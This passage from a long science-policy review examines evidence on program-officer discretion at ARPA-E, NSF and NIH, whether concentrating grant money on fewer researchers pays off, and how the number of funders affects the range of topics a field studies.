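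With so few projects, the study could have missed fairly large differences. Projects below the line were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects that would have been rejected if ranked by their lowest reviewer score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, perhaps because harsh reviewers sometimes spotted real flaws.

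The high-scoring projects had the support of both the reviewers and the director, while the promoted ones had mainly the director's. If the scores contained useful information that the directors had missed, the high-scoring projects should have done better. If the groups did perform equally, perhaps the directors already knew most of what they could have learned from the scores, or perhaps neither the directors nor the reviewers could tell good projects from bad ones.

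Researchers could separate these explanations by following the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected. If those did worse than the promoted projects, the directors were improving the selection. Goldstein and Kearney had no data on the rejected proposals' outcomes. They also point out that publications and patents are poor measures of an agency that aims to transform the energy system, which could take decades. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

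Goldstein and Kearney cite two other studies, which found that ARPA-E's projects compared favorably with other Department of Energy research on papers and patents, and that the startups it backed were more innovative than other clean-energy startups. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that ARPA-E objected to the startup study because it left out companies that grew out of university research the agency funds. Both comparisons reflect everything ARPA-E does differently, including how it manages projects, so they don't test program officers' discretion alone.

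### Why NSF's staff held back

NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research gave staff more freedom than ARPA-E's directors have, because proposals didn't go to outside reviewers. Researchers usually talked to a program officer before sending a proposal of a few pages. NSF made 4,972 of these awards, averaging about $54,000. The claim that one small grant in ten led to transformative results is based on this program.

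Wagner and Alexander, who evaluated the program for NSF, made the claim in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013). They interviewed 20 program managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees (80% replied), and checked publications, citations and patents. Their baseline was the expectation in a 2007 report that about 3% of research projects would be transformative.

Wagner and Alexander's article doesn't support the claim in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024) that they defined "transformative" rigorously. At one point, they describe the successes as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry", which would mean about 500 new fields for $284 million. They picked their examples from projects that the grantee or the program officer had described as potentially transformative, then checked the results. Their 3% baseline was only an expectation,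 and they had no control group.

Some of the examples are still impressive. In the early 1990s, one grant paid for work on identifying DNA by passing it through tiny pores in a membrane, an idea that had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Another went to a biologist who suspected that gene activity in honeybees' brains affected their behavior. He had not wanted to write a full proposal because other scientists didn't think honeybees were suitable for genomic research.

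Panels often funded later proposals that built on the work. Two-thirds of the grantees who answered the survey had used their results in a regular grant proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had already won funding, at a time when NSF funded fewer than a quarter of the proposals it reviewed. The exploratory grants may have helped researchers collect the preliminary data that panels wanted. But researchers whose ideas failed had less reason to apply, and the officers may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

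Most grantees don't seem to have been trying to avoid a cautious panel. Only about a quarter said that an extremely important reason for seeking the grant was that reviewers would find the idea too risky, new, controversial or far from accepted thinking. Others may have wanted money quickly or with less paperwork.

Staff could spend up to 5% of their budgets on these awards, but the 2001 review put the actual share at about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF didn't reward staff for taking risks. They also take the high success rate as a sign of caution. That is less convincing, since good judgment or a generous definition of success would produce the same rate. According to Lang, the programs that replaced these grants, including RAPID, together stayed below 3% of NSF's budget even in the first year of the pandemic.

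Lang proposes hiring program managers whose only job is to award small, fast grants. That would at least remove the temptation to put the money into larger, safer projects. NSF has also tried sharing the decision among its staff. *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire* (Bobronnikov 2017) describes the agency's INSPIRE program, in which staff, rather than an outside panel, reviewed proposals, but applicants first needed support from more than one NSF directorate.

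### Staff picks at NIH

NIH staff could depart from the ranking even when institutes used funding lines. A 2020 study by the economists Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness examined postdoctoral fellowships that NIH had awarded out of score order. The staff's picks did not clearly do better in later research than the reviewers' choices, which is some evidence against assuming that staff can spot talent that reviewers miss. But staff sometimes fund out of order for other reasons, such as supporting a neglected field, and later careers are a poor test of whether they met those goals.

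NIH's move away from funding lines gives staff more room to use their judgment, but the effect on research won't be known for years. If NIH hides numerical scores from program staff, as planned, it could keep the scores and later check whether the funded projects with better scores had done better. That would show how much information the staff had lost.

### Changing and stopping projects

ARPA-E's directors stay involved after making an award. The law requires them to recommend ending projects that don't meet expectations, according to the National Academies.

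Suppose a funder has $20 million for projects that cost $1 million a year for two years and succeed 20% of the time. If it funds every project for both years, it can pay for ten and expect two successes. If a program officer stops half of them after a year, the average cost falls to $1.5 million, and the same money starts about 13 projects. The funder can then expect about 2.7 successes if none of the stopped projects would have worked, but only 1.3 if the officer stops projects at random. In this example, stopping projects early leads to more successes only if the officer keeps more than three-quarters of the projects that would have succeeded.

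Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E staff often changed projects while they were under way, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. But ARPA-E seems to have extended more projects than it cut, or at least to have extended projects by more than it cut them. In Goldstein and Kearney's later study, the average project was due to last 2.2 years and took 2.7, and its award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

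This may partly answer the worry that early exits put scientists off slow or uncertain projects. A director who can see why a team missed a milestone can give it more time, whereas a panel that meets every five years can do little except renew the grant or end it. But ARPA-E's milestones suit engineering, where it is often clear whether a battery stores enough energy. Milestones are harder to write for research whose goal may change along the way. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model fits research with a practical mission, on technologies at an early stage of improvement, in fields where the existing system is bad at turning ideas into products.

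### Scouts and regrantors

Some private funders let people outside their staff choose grants. These regrantors, or scouts, are often working scientists who get a budget to award at their own discretion. The Hypothesis Fund has scientist scouts look for early-stage ideas, and the Experiment Foundation calls its scouts "science angels".

Lang, who runs the Experiment Foundation, reports that the angels made 250 grants in about three years, mostly of less than $10,000. The foundation needed only one half-time staff member and a few dozen angels. Together, the grants probably cost less than two average R01s.

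The model has some appeal in theory. A few dozen people choosing separately are more like the ten independent officers in the earlier example than a panel, and they can find projects through their own contacts without waiting for applications. But Lang gives no data on what the grants achieved, and he wrote his essay partly to raise money. He says the program has helped start hundreds of projects and careers, but small grants often go to work that would have started anyway.

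Lang also argues that funders should favor small grants, partly because an experienced ARPA funder told him she had found no correlation between a grant's size and its success. Even if she was right, this is weak evidence, because funders tend to give more money to harder or more expensive projects, which could hide a benefit of larger grants.

He says that choosing early-stage research is a separate skill from doing it. If so, a funder would want to keep its best scouts and replace the others, but it would struggle to tell which scouts are best. Suppose a good scout picks a major success one time in ten, and a poor scout one time in twenty. After ten grants each, the good scout has a 35% chance of having no major successes, and the poor one has a 60% chance. An ARPA-E director with 20 projects is only a little easier to judge. A funder could learn more by reading the scouts' reasons for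 their choices and tracking earlier signs of progress.

### What discretion seems to need

The ARPA-E and NSF studies suggest some conditions for discretion to work, but nobody has tested them separately. One is that the people choosing grants know the field. All 32 ARPA-E program directors in the National Academies' data had research doctorates in science or engineering, and most had worked in industry. At NSF, Wagner and Alexander found that the most successful exploratory grants came from discussions between a researcher and a knowledgeable officer. Researchers often couldn't tell in advance that their own work might be transformative.

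Program officers also need a reason to take risks. Goldstein and Kearney think that ARPA-E's limited terms help, because directors can't build a long career at the agency by making safe choices. Several directors told the National Academies that the short term motivated them, as did a budget that let them support about 20 projects at a time, compared with two or three at even the largest technology or venture capital firms.

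Limited terms create a risk that directors will favor potential employers, because they soon need another job in the field they have been funding. Of the 16 who had left ARPA-E by 2017, five were in industry, five were in academia, and four had since held a mixture of jobs. The National Academies didn't report any cases of such favoritism, but they weren't looking for them. ARPA-E assigns a proposal to a different director when the first has a conflict of interest, but this doesn't cover employers the director hasn't yet considered.

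Favoritism can be unintentional. ARPA-E finds new program directors mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 directors were men. The National Academies couldn't tell whether this reflected the pool of qualified people or the way ARPA-E recruits. Recruiting by word of mouth could also produce directors who think alike, which would weaken the case for having several.

NSF's exploratory grants depended on contacts too. In 2005, 76% of these proposals won funding, mostly because officers had already discouraged unsuitable ones in conversation. This saved a lot of wasted writing, but the figures leave out researchers who didn't know they could call an officer. Up to a quarter of the grants went to people who had already received one, which could reflect favoritism or officers returning to researchers who had done well. Wagner and Alexander also found several women among the program's most highly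 cited scientists, but they couldn't test whether the program had helped racial minorities.

Peer review also has problems with insiders, so it is useful to compare how easily those problems can be detected under each system. ARPA-E asks for outside scores even though its directors can ignore them, and Goldstein and Kearney's study was possible only because the agency had kept those scores. Similar records for scouts would take little work. A scout could write a paragraph on each choice, listing any connection to the recipient and a few serious alternatives, and the funder could later compare how the recipients and the alternatives turned out.

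### Political direction

A score cutoff for funding protects officials as well as applicants. Staff who follow the scores can tell a politician, or a friend with a proposal, that the decision wasn't theirs. Without a cutoff, program officers are free to back unusual ideas, but also to reject good ones for reasons unrelated to science.

Individual discretion over grants has already become a problem at NIH. Ginexi's *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant* quotes an August 7, 2025 executive order that requires senior political appointees to review and approve grants at federal agencies. The order directs them to "use their independent judgment" and not "routinely defer" to others' recommendations. Ginexi, who opposes the change, takes this to mean that appointees can override peer review. NOTUS's *'Graveyard for Grants'* reports that political reviews have held up hundreds of NIH awards,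 including some for research on maternal health, contraceptives and drug abuse, at a stage that used to come just before the money went out.

The power to stop projects is open to the same abuse. *A Chance to Do Their Work* (2025), an article in The New Journal, a student magazine at Yale, reports that NIH used to end fewer than twenty grants a year, almost all for serious charges such as fraud. NIH then stopped funding early-career scientists because they had won a certain award through a track for diverse applicants, whatever the merit of their projects. ARPA-E's directors, by contrast, end projects that aren't working.

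A high-scoring application can go unfunded because an expert backed an unusual project instead, or because an appointee blocked an unwelcome one. The two cases can look the same in a funder's statistics, so outsiders need the written reasons to tell them apart. The records that NIH now requires of its institutes won't help much, because they are internal and don't cover the applications that institutes turn down.

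## Does concentrating money on fewer researchers produce more?

Concentrating money on fewer researchers probably doesn't produce more once each has a moderate amount. In most studies, researchers with more money publish more, but not in proportion, so the same budget spread over more people should yield more papers and citations. Some of the methods make small grants look better than they are, so this evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Better evidence comes from comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. Those who narrowly win go on to receive much more money than those who narrowly lose, but their output isn't detectably better.

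### When does splitting the money work?

Suppose a laboratory's output is proportional to its funding raised to the power 0.6 (an invented figure, though within the range of published estimates). Returns then diminish, so doubling the laboratory's budget multiplies its output by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Spending the same extra money on a second, equally good laboratory doubles total output. Four such laboratories splitting a budget equally would together produce about 1.7 times as much as one laboratory with all of it. If the power were 1.2, they would produce only about three-quarters as much.

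Large differences in talent strengthen the case for concentration. Suppose one of two scientists produces twice as much as the other at any budget. If output scales with funding to the power of 0.6, the best plan gives the stronger scientist 85% of the money, and total output is about 8% higher than with an even split. But if the funder mistakes the weaker scientist for the stronger one, output is 22% lower than with an even split. The funder has to identify the stronger scientist correctly about 73% of the time for this plan to beat an even split on average.

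In the best plan, both scientists produce the same amount per dollar. So, as a rough test, a funder has probably concentrated its money too much if its best-funded researchers produce less per dollar than the others.

Fixed costs can also favor concentration. Suppose a laboratory has to spend $200,000 a year on equipment and core staff, and only money beyond that adds to its output. The best budget is then $500,000 per laboratory, so a funder with $2 million should back four. If it backed ten, each would get $200,000 and produce nothing. A telescope is an extreme case, because a partly built one produces nothing. Gigerenzer and colleagues list shared infrastructure among the arguments for concentration, along with the very uneven distribution of output between scientists and the claim that small groups lack the "critical mass" for ideas to spread.

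### What the grant data show

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested this on 374 Canadian researchers with grants from NSERC, Canada's main funder of natural sciences and engineering. They estimated the exponent relating grant size to each of four measures of output over four years. An exponent of 1 means that researchers with twice the money had twice the output, and an exponent of 0.4 means they had only about a third more.

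| Output measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Fortin and Currie also asked whether large grants are a better way to get outstanding papers. The best paper of a researcher with twice the average grant should receive 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But the same money could fund two researchers with average grants, and results vary so much between people that the better of the two has a good chance of being excellent. Fortin and Currie estimated that the well-funded researcher's best paper drew 14% fewer citations than the pair's best paper, and that the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers.

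The table is less clear support for spreading money than the paper suggests. None of the three citation figures is statistically distinguishable from 1. Excluding grants below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year raised the figure for papers to 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry, which looks like proportional returns.

Money from other sources could also make returns seem to diminish more than they do. This can happen even if everyone gets the same amount, so Fortin and Currie are wrong that unseen funding would change their conclusions only if it went mainly to people with small NSERC grants. Suppose two researchers each get $50,000 from elsewhere, and their NSERC grants are $50,000 and $100,000. The second has twice the grant but only 1.5 times the budget. If output were exactly proportional to budget, the table would show an exponent of 0.58 for these two, and returns would seem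 to diminish sharply.

Two of their other checks are more convincing. Researchers who also held grants from Canada's health research agency, which were usually much larger, were not significantly more productive than those who didn't. When a researcher's NSERC funding rose from one four-year period to the next, their paper count did not predictably rise. This second comparison is stronger because it compares each researcher with their own earlier record.

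Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, review the wider literature, including several analyses of NIH grants. Jeremy Berg examined 2,938 grants from NIGMS, the NIH institute behind the MIRA. Output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. The lower threshold is not far above the $210,000 a year that a typical early-career R01 from NIGMS paid. Michael Lauer and colleagues studied a larger group, the 71,936 researchers whom NIH funded between 1996 and 2014, and also found diminishing returns in citations.

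Other NIH results are less clear. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns on 1,755 R01s diminished only above about $4.5 million per grant. The heart institute's stimulus grants were much smaller than its regular grants (a median of $1.03 million versus $1.87 million) but matched them in citation impact per dollar. This is consistent with returns proportional to funding, though the smaller grants had worse review scores, which may have hidden an advantage of small size.

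Of the 19 studies of grant size that Aagaard and colleagues found, 17 reported diminishing returns, no effect or a negative effect. The other two found that better-funded researchers did better, but did not check whether the gains shrank as grants grew. One of the most extreme results comes from South Africa, where a national program gave selected professors well-funded research chairs. Each extra paper from a chair holder cost 22 times as much as one from a similar researcher without a chair.

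A count of 17 out of 19 overstates the agreement. Almost any activity has diminishing returns eventually, so a funder needs to know whether its grants are already large enough that splitting them would help. Estimates of that size vary widely. Of the 24 studies of funding and performance in the review, 10 only correlated money with output. More than half of the wider literature is about North America, and about half covers medicine. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, although they think most countries have concentrated funding too much.

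Two biases in this kind of study work in opposite directions. Better researchers tend to get more money, which should exaggerate the benefit of large grants, so finding diminishing returns anyway is fairly strong evidence that they are real. But larger grants also go to more expensive research, which can make returns appear to diminish. A laboratory that keeps thousands of mice will publish fewer papers per dollar than a theorist with a laptop, and moving its money to the theorist might produce more papers but less of the knowledge that only mouse experiments can provide. Even HHMI investigators, who are a selected elite, didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants.

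### How much does one more grant add?

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applicants for NIH grants and found that winning one, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only one additional paper over the next five years. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, cite this finding and report a similar result from Britain. They studied applicants for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, comparing 408 winners with 406 finalists who lost. They weighted the losers to resemble the winners in age, publications, earlier income and other characteristics.

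The winners later raised more research money, but did not publish more or receive more citations overall. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, while winning made no clear difference for men. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that mentoring and protected time around maternity leave may have helped. The difference between men and women is borderline significant on most citation measures, so it needs to be replicated elsewhere. Viney works for UKRI, which runs the council.

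A small effect on one applicant doesn't mean the money is wasted. Suppose a scientist who loses an NIH grant wins one from a charity instead and publishes just as much. The charity then has less money for other scientists, and the papers they would have written don't appear in the comparison. Cutting the whole NIH budget could therefore do far more damage than these studies imply.

The small effects also complicate the case for spreading money. If an extra grant adds little to a successful researcher's output, funders should look for someone who would gain more. But applicants who narrowly miss a grant also seem to do nearly as well without it, at least in papers and citations. Spreading money probably helps most when it reaches people who couldn't continue their research otherwise.

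### How early luck leads to concentration

Funders can concentrate money without deciding to. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "Matthew effect", named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Scientists who already have recognition and resources receive more of both, which helps them win more again. This cumulative advantage is hard to tell apart from talent, because talented people also keep winning.

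In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used a Dutch program for early-career scientists to separate the effect of winning a grant from differences between applicants. The funder awards grants of €250,000 strictly by score, so they could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much from later competitions as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Applicants on the same side of the cutoff whose ranks differed just as much did not differ significantly in later funding.

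Some of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for later funding. Among narrow winners, 59% applied for the program's mid-career grant, compared with 40% of narrow losers. Overall, 26% of the winners and 10% of the losers won one, which means that 44% of winners who applied succeeded, compared with 25% of losers who applied. The difference in application rates explains roughly a third to a half of the difference in awards. Most of the losers hadn't left academia or moved abroad.

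The rest could be due to prestige, since reviewers of the second application could see that the applicant had won before. Winners also had time and money to prepare a better proposal. Bol and colleagues can't separate these explanations, but they found no jump at the funding line in papers, citations or the h-index (a measure that combines the two). So, judging by citations, the winners' later success probably didn't come from the first grant improving their work. Winning did raise the chance of becoming a full professor from 19% to 28%.

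The gap of €180,000 is 40% of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants. Chance in one scoring round can therefore explain a large part of who ends up well funded. As an inexpensive remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. An applicant who knows they missed by one place has much more reason to try again than one who only receives a rejection.

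### The near-losers who did better

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, made a similar comparison at NIH and found a more surprising result. They followed junior scientists who applied for an R01 between 1990 and 2005 and scored close to the funding line. Of these, 561 narrowly won and 623 narrowly lost. The two groups had similar publications, citations, experience and institutions beforehand.

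A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. But the near-losers who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, with about $290,000 less NIH funding each over the first five years. In that period, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. A similar gap in highly cited papers persisted over the next five years.

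Near-losers still had a higher share of highly cited papers after Wang and colleagues accounted for the possibility that losing had weeded out weaker scientists. They removed the winners with the least successful papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, which should give the remaining winners the largest possible boost from weeding out. The near-losers' advantage is less certain per person, because the regression estimate for the number of highly cited papers each scientist wrote was no longer statistically significant after the removal.

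Nobody knows why the near-losers improved. They hadn't found more money elsewhere, and changes in collaborators, institution or research direction did not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think the setback may have taught them lessons or made them work harder, but can't confirm this with their data. They also warn against deliberately putting obstacles in front of young scientists, since only those who stay in science gain the advantage.

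Rejection probably didn't make the near-losers as a group more productive. If 80 of 100 winners and 68 of 100 near-losers stay active, and each publishes ten papers, the winners will write about 106 highly cited papers and the near-losers about 109. The 80 is an assumption, and the calculation ignores anything people published after leaving, but it suggests the two groups contributed about the same.

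The funding gap between near-winners and near-losers kept widening in the Netherlands but had closed by the second five years in the United States. This is probably because Bol and colleagues, who studied the Dutch case, counted everyone, including people who stopped applying, while Wang and colleagues mostly compared Americans who kept going. In both countries, near-losers seem to have been about as good as near-winners, and the main harm of rejecting them was that many stopped competing.

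Both studies describe people close to the funding cutoff, so they don't show what happens when a funder gives five grants to a scientist far above it. They do show that past funding is a poor guide to who deserves more. Reviewers who treat an earlier grant as evidence of quality are partly rewarding luck a second time. In Fortin and Currie's study, the best predictor of a researcher's later impact was their earlier impact, whether or not their funding had changed. A funder that wants to favor strong researchers would therefore do better to read their work than to go by how many grants they have.

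### More people, or more topics?

Even if spreading money produces more papers, they could all be on the same subjects, though its advocates often assume they won't be. Fortin and Currie compare researchers to genetic mutants, and argue that a more varied group is more likely to include some who suit an unpredictable future. If each laboratory independently had a 5% chance of pursuing an unpopular approach, the chance that at least one would do so would be 40% with ten laboratories and 87% with forty.

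Spreading money across many laboratories makes research more varied only if the laboratories choose their projects independently. If they all have to satisfy similar panels, forty small grants may fund forty similar, safe projects. One large laboratory with secure funding might explore a wider range of topics, as some HHMI investigators did when they moved into new diseases and model organisms. Larger grants alone don't seem to have that effect, since the professors Myers and Tham surveyed said they would mostly use extra money to expand ongoing projects.

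Far fewer studies examine which topics researchers work on than how much they produce. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023), Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino analyzed 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that started between 1991 and 2013. They looked for "emerging keywords", the 5% of subject terms whose use in the medical literature was growing fastest in a given year. Researchers with larger grants generally used more of these keywords, but the smallest grants, those under 5 million yen a year (roughly $45,000), were the most effective per yen. Grant types that gave small sums to a wide range of researchers without outstanding records also did well.

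The measure probably favors small grants, because Ohniwa and colleagues counted the emerging keywords in everything grantees published over six years, whoever funded it, and divided by the size of the grant. Suppose two scientists would each use 20 emerging keywords without a grant. One gets 2 million yen and uses 21, and the other gets 40 million and uses 40. The first scores 10.5 keywords per million yen and the second scores 1, although each million yen added half a keyword in both cases. The study therefore can't show that small grants cause more new topics per yen, though it shows that researchers with modest grants work on plenty of them.

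An emerging keyword also indicates that a topic is growing, not that a field is varied. If a thousand grantees all adopted the same fashionable technique, they would score very well. Competition might even push researchers toward fashionable topics. The only change in behavior Wang and colleagues could detect among near-losers was a slight tendency to publish more on hot topics.

To test directly how concentration affects variety, researchers would have to measure how evenly a country's money is spread over topics, then compare periods or funders with different levels of recipient concentration. Madsen and Aagaard point out in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* that most studies of concentration cover one funder at a time. Such studies can mislead, because several funders with similar standards can each give a modest grant to the same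 person without noticing the total. Concentration among funders is a separate problem from concentration among recipients, since a single funder could support hundreds of laboratories.

National figures suggest that research money is already quite concentrated. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* reports that about 10% of NIH's project funding goes to the top 1% of researchers. Whether that is too much depends on how much better those researchers are than others, and on how much of their work they would still do with half the money.

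Germany's Excellence Initiative concentrated money on selected universities. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* summarizes the mixed results. Most of the winners were already average or leading universities. One study found that they published more but with less scientific impact, and others found that they became less efficient. This is only indirect evidence about laboratories, because a selected university may still divide its money among hundreds of people.

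In the United States, fewer laboratories won NIH grants in 2025 because NIH shifted towards paying for grants in full at the start. The shift should free up some money in later years, because NIH won't owe further installments on those grants. The Dutch and American near-miss studies suggest that a temporary shortage could still do lasting harm, because some of the people turned down in 2025 may not apply again when there is more money.

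In Britain, UKRI has funded George Richardson and Rhodri Leng to study how its funding is distributed across research areas, as part of the metascience projects it announced in 2025. They will examine how concentration affects the country's competitiveness and its ability to adapt when priorities change. If they can link topics to grant holders, they could also check whether areas with many small grants cover a wider range of questions than areas where a few groups hold most of the money.

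## Does having few funders narrow what a field studies?

Having few funders probably narrows a field if each pays only for the approaches it finds most promising. But a single funder could deliberately support a wide range of approaches, and several funders who think alike will leave the same gaps as one. There are fairly good theoretical explanations for why fields narrow, and good evidence that scientists crowd onto familiar topics, but hardly anyone has compared fields with different numbers of funders.

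### Why a field should divide its labor

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a hypothetical group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can choose between two methods, and everyone agrees that the first is more likely to work. Each chemist therefore has good reason to use the first, but if they all do, the whole field fails when that method doesn't work.

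Kitcher models the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it as

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited people and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. Each additional person helps less than the one before. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the two chances add up. With everybody on the first method, the field has a 59% chance of success. The best split, 12 and 8, gives it 79%. Dividing the work isn't always right, though. With these figures, a field of four people or fewer should put everyone on the first method.

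Personal ambition can lead researchers to spread out somewhat across methods, even if they aren't trying to help their field. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, the first method becomes less attractive as more chemists choose it. They settle into a 15–5 split, where nobody gains by switching, and the field's chance of success is 76%.

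Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a similar case for the custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first, which he thinks is especially good at spreading resources efficiently among research programs. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defense assumes findings replicate. If many don't, a rule that rewards only the first result discourages people from checking it. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, are more cautious than Strevens. In their economic models, self-interest can spread researchers efficiently but doesn't always.

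Prize-seeking works badly when a method needs several people before it gets anywhere. Kitcher has a second formula for this case. If a method reaches its full potential with *m* people, its chance of success with fewer is

*p*(3*n*² − 2*n*³/*m*) / *m*²

Suppose *m* is 8 for both methods. With all 20 chemists on the first method, each has a 3% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched alone would have about a 1.3% chance, so nobody switches. If four switched together, each would have a 3.75% chance, and the field's chance of success would rise from 60% to 75%. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this problem by switching their whole group at once. A funder could do the same by paying for several people to switch together, which is easier with a large budget.

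Kitcher's argument supports variety in research, but not necessarily variety in funders. His ideal is a "philosopher-monarch" who knows each method's odds of success and assigns every scientist to a method. A single funder who did that would get better results than scientists competing for a prize. But one who ranked proposals by promise and paid for the best could easily end up with everyone on the most promising method. Real funders also don't know the odds, whereas Kitcher's models assume that everyone does, that all scientists are equally able, and that their number is fixed.

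### How a field can settle too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between options, such as two medical treatments, without knowing each one's odds of success. They use whichever looks better so far and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. If early trials happen to make the better treatment look worse, everyone who hears about them may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

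For example, suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. If one group tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is a 17% chance that it will cure four or fewer. If all the other groups read that result and give up, the field abandons the better treatment. If four groups each treat ten patients before reading one another's results, the chance that all four will get a result that poor is less than 0.1%.

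*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) found that in some situations a community is more reliable, but slower to reach an answer, when its members know less about one another's results. Zollman (2009) applies the idea to stomach ulcers. Researchers had suspected since the 19th century that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any, and most of the field dropped the idea until Marshall and Warren revived it.

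The scientists in these models never test an option that looks worse, which makes early mistakes hard to undo. Later modelers found that the benefit of poor communication depends heavily on such assumptions, and some argue that telling scientists to communicate less is bad advice. Some experimental evidence does support the benefit, however. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems, and varied how efficiently information could travel through each group. The groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. But the contestants could see whether one solution was better than another, which scientists in a young field often can't.

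Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science* that the mechanisms that keep a field varied can also stop it from quickly agreeing on a theory that works.

A field with one funder resembles Zollman's well-connected community, even if its scientists rarely talk to each other, because a disappointing result changes the views of the organization that decides what everyone can afford to do next. With several funders, at least one might not hear about the result or might interpret it differently, and so keep funding the work.

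### Leaving the risky work to others

Scientists may also explore too little because most of the benefits go to others. Suppose a scientist who tries an unpopular idea loses 1 unit of output and has a 10% chance of a discovery worth 3 units to each of the ten scientists in the field. That scientist loses 0.7 units on average while the field as a whole gains 2, so each of the ten would prefer that someone else try the idea.

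Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated scientists who choose how often to test an option that looks worse. Left alone, the scientists explored less than would have been best for the group. They conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve the results. Their model assumes that scientists learn freely from one another's failures, which is optimistic because many failures are never published.

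O'Connor (2017) offers a different explanation. The way research groups form, produce work and dissolve may itself put risky science at a disadvantage, so cautious groups would become more common even if nobody chose to be cautious.

Neither explanation gives a clear reason to prefer many funders. A funder who cares about the whole field has a reason to pay for the unpopular idea in the example, because it counts the full gain of 2. Ten small funders who cared only about their own grantees would face the same temptation as the scientists. Private foundations with a shared goal may do better, but each can still hope that another will pay for the projects that are unlikely to succeed.

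### Do scientists really crowd together?

The best evidence that having few funders narrows what a field studies comes from biomedicine. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) analyzed millions of articles published over 30 years, treating knowledge as a network and each experiment as an attempt to uncover more of it. Scientists mostly explored around central, important molecules in this network. Rzhetsky and colleagues estimate that this slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where taking more risks and repeating less work would uncover the network faster.

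Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, sorted studies of chemical relationships into five strategies, ranging from exploring something new to repeating a known relationship, and found that biomedicine had become more focused on established knowledge over time. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in three decades of research on baker's yeast, where scientists preferred familiar subjects to new ones.

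Scientists have sensible reasons for this crowding. According to *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), a later paper by members of Rzhetsky's team, a popular drug or mechanism was more likely to prove useful in a new context than a neglected one. The conservative strategy also gave scientists the steady output their careers required. The estimated loss depends on assuming that the goal is to uncover the network quickly, but a tenth finding about a protein involved in common cancers may matter more to patients than the first finding about an obscure protein.

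Biomedicine has many funders, including charities, companies and governments around the world, yet its scientists still concentrate on similar topics. Adding funders therefore isn't enough to make a field varied. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans, one of the researchers on these studies, suggested rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs did, or funding people instead of projects so that they can spread risk across their own work.

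### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

If a dominant funder changes its priorities, the scientists it supports may not follow. Myers measured how reluctant scientists are to change topics by studying NIH competitions that set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors. He compared scientists' past publications with each competition's topic, then looked at who applied.

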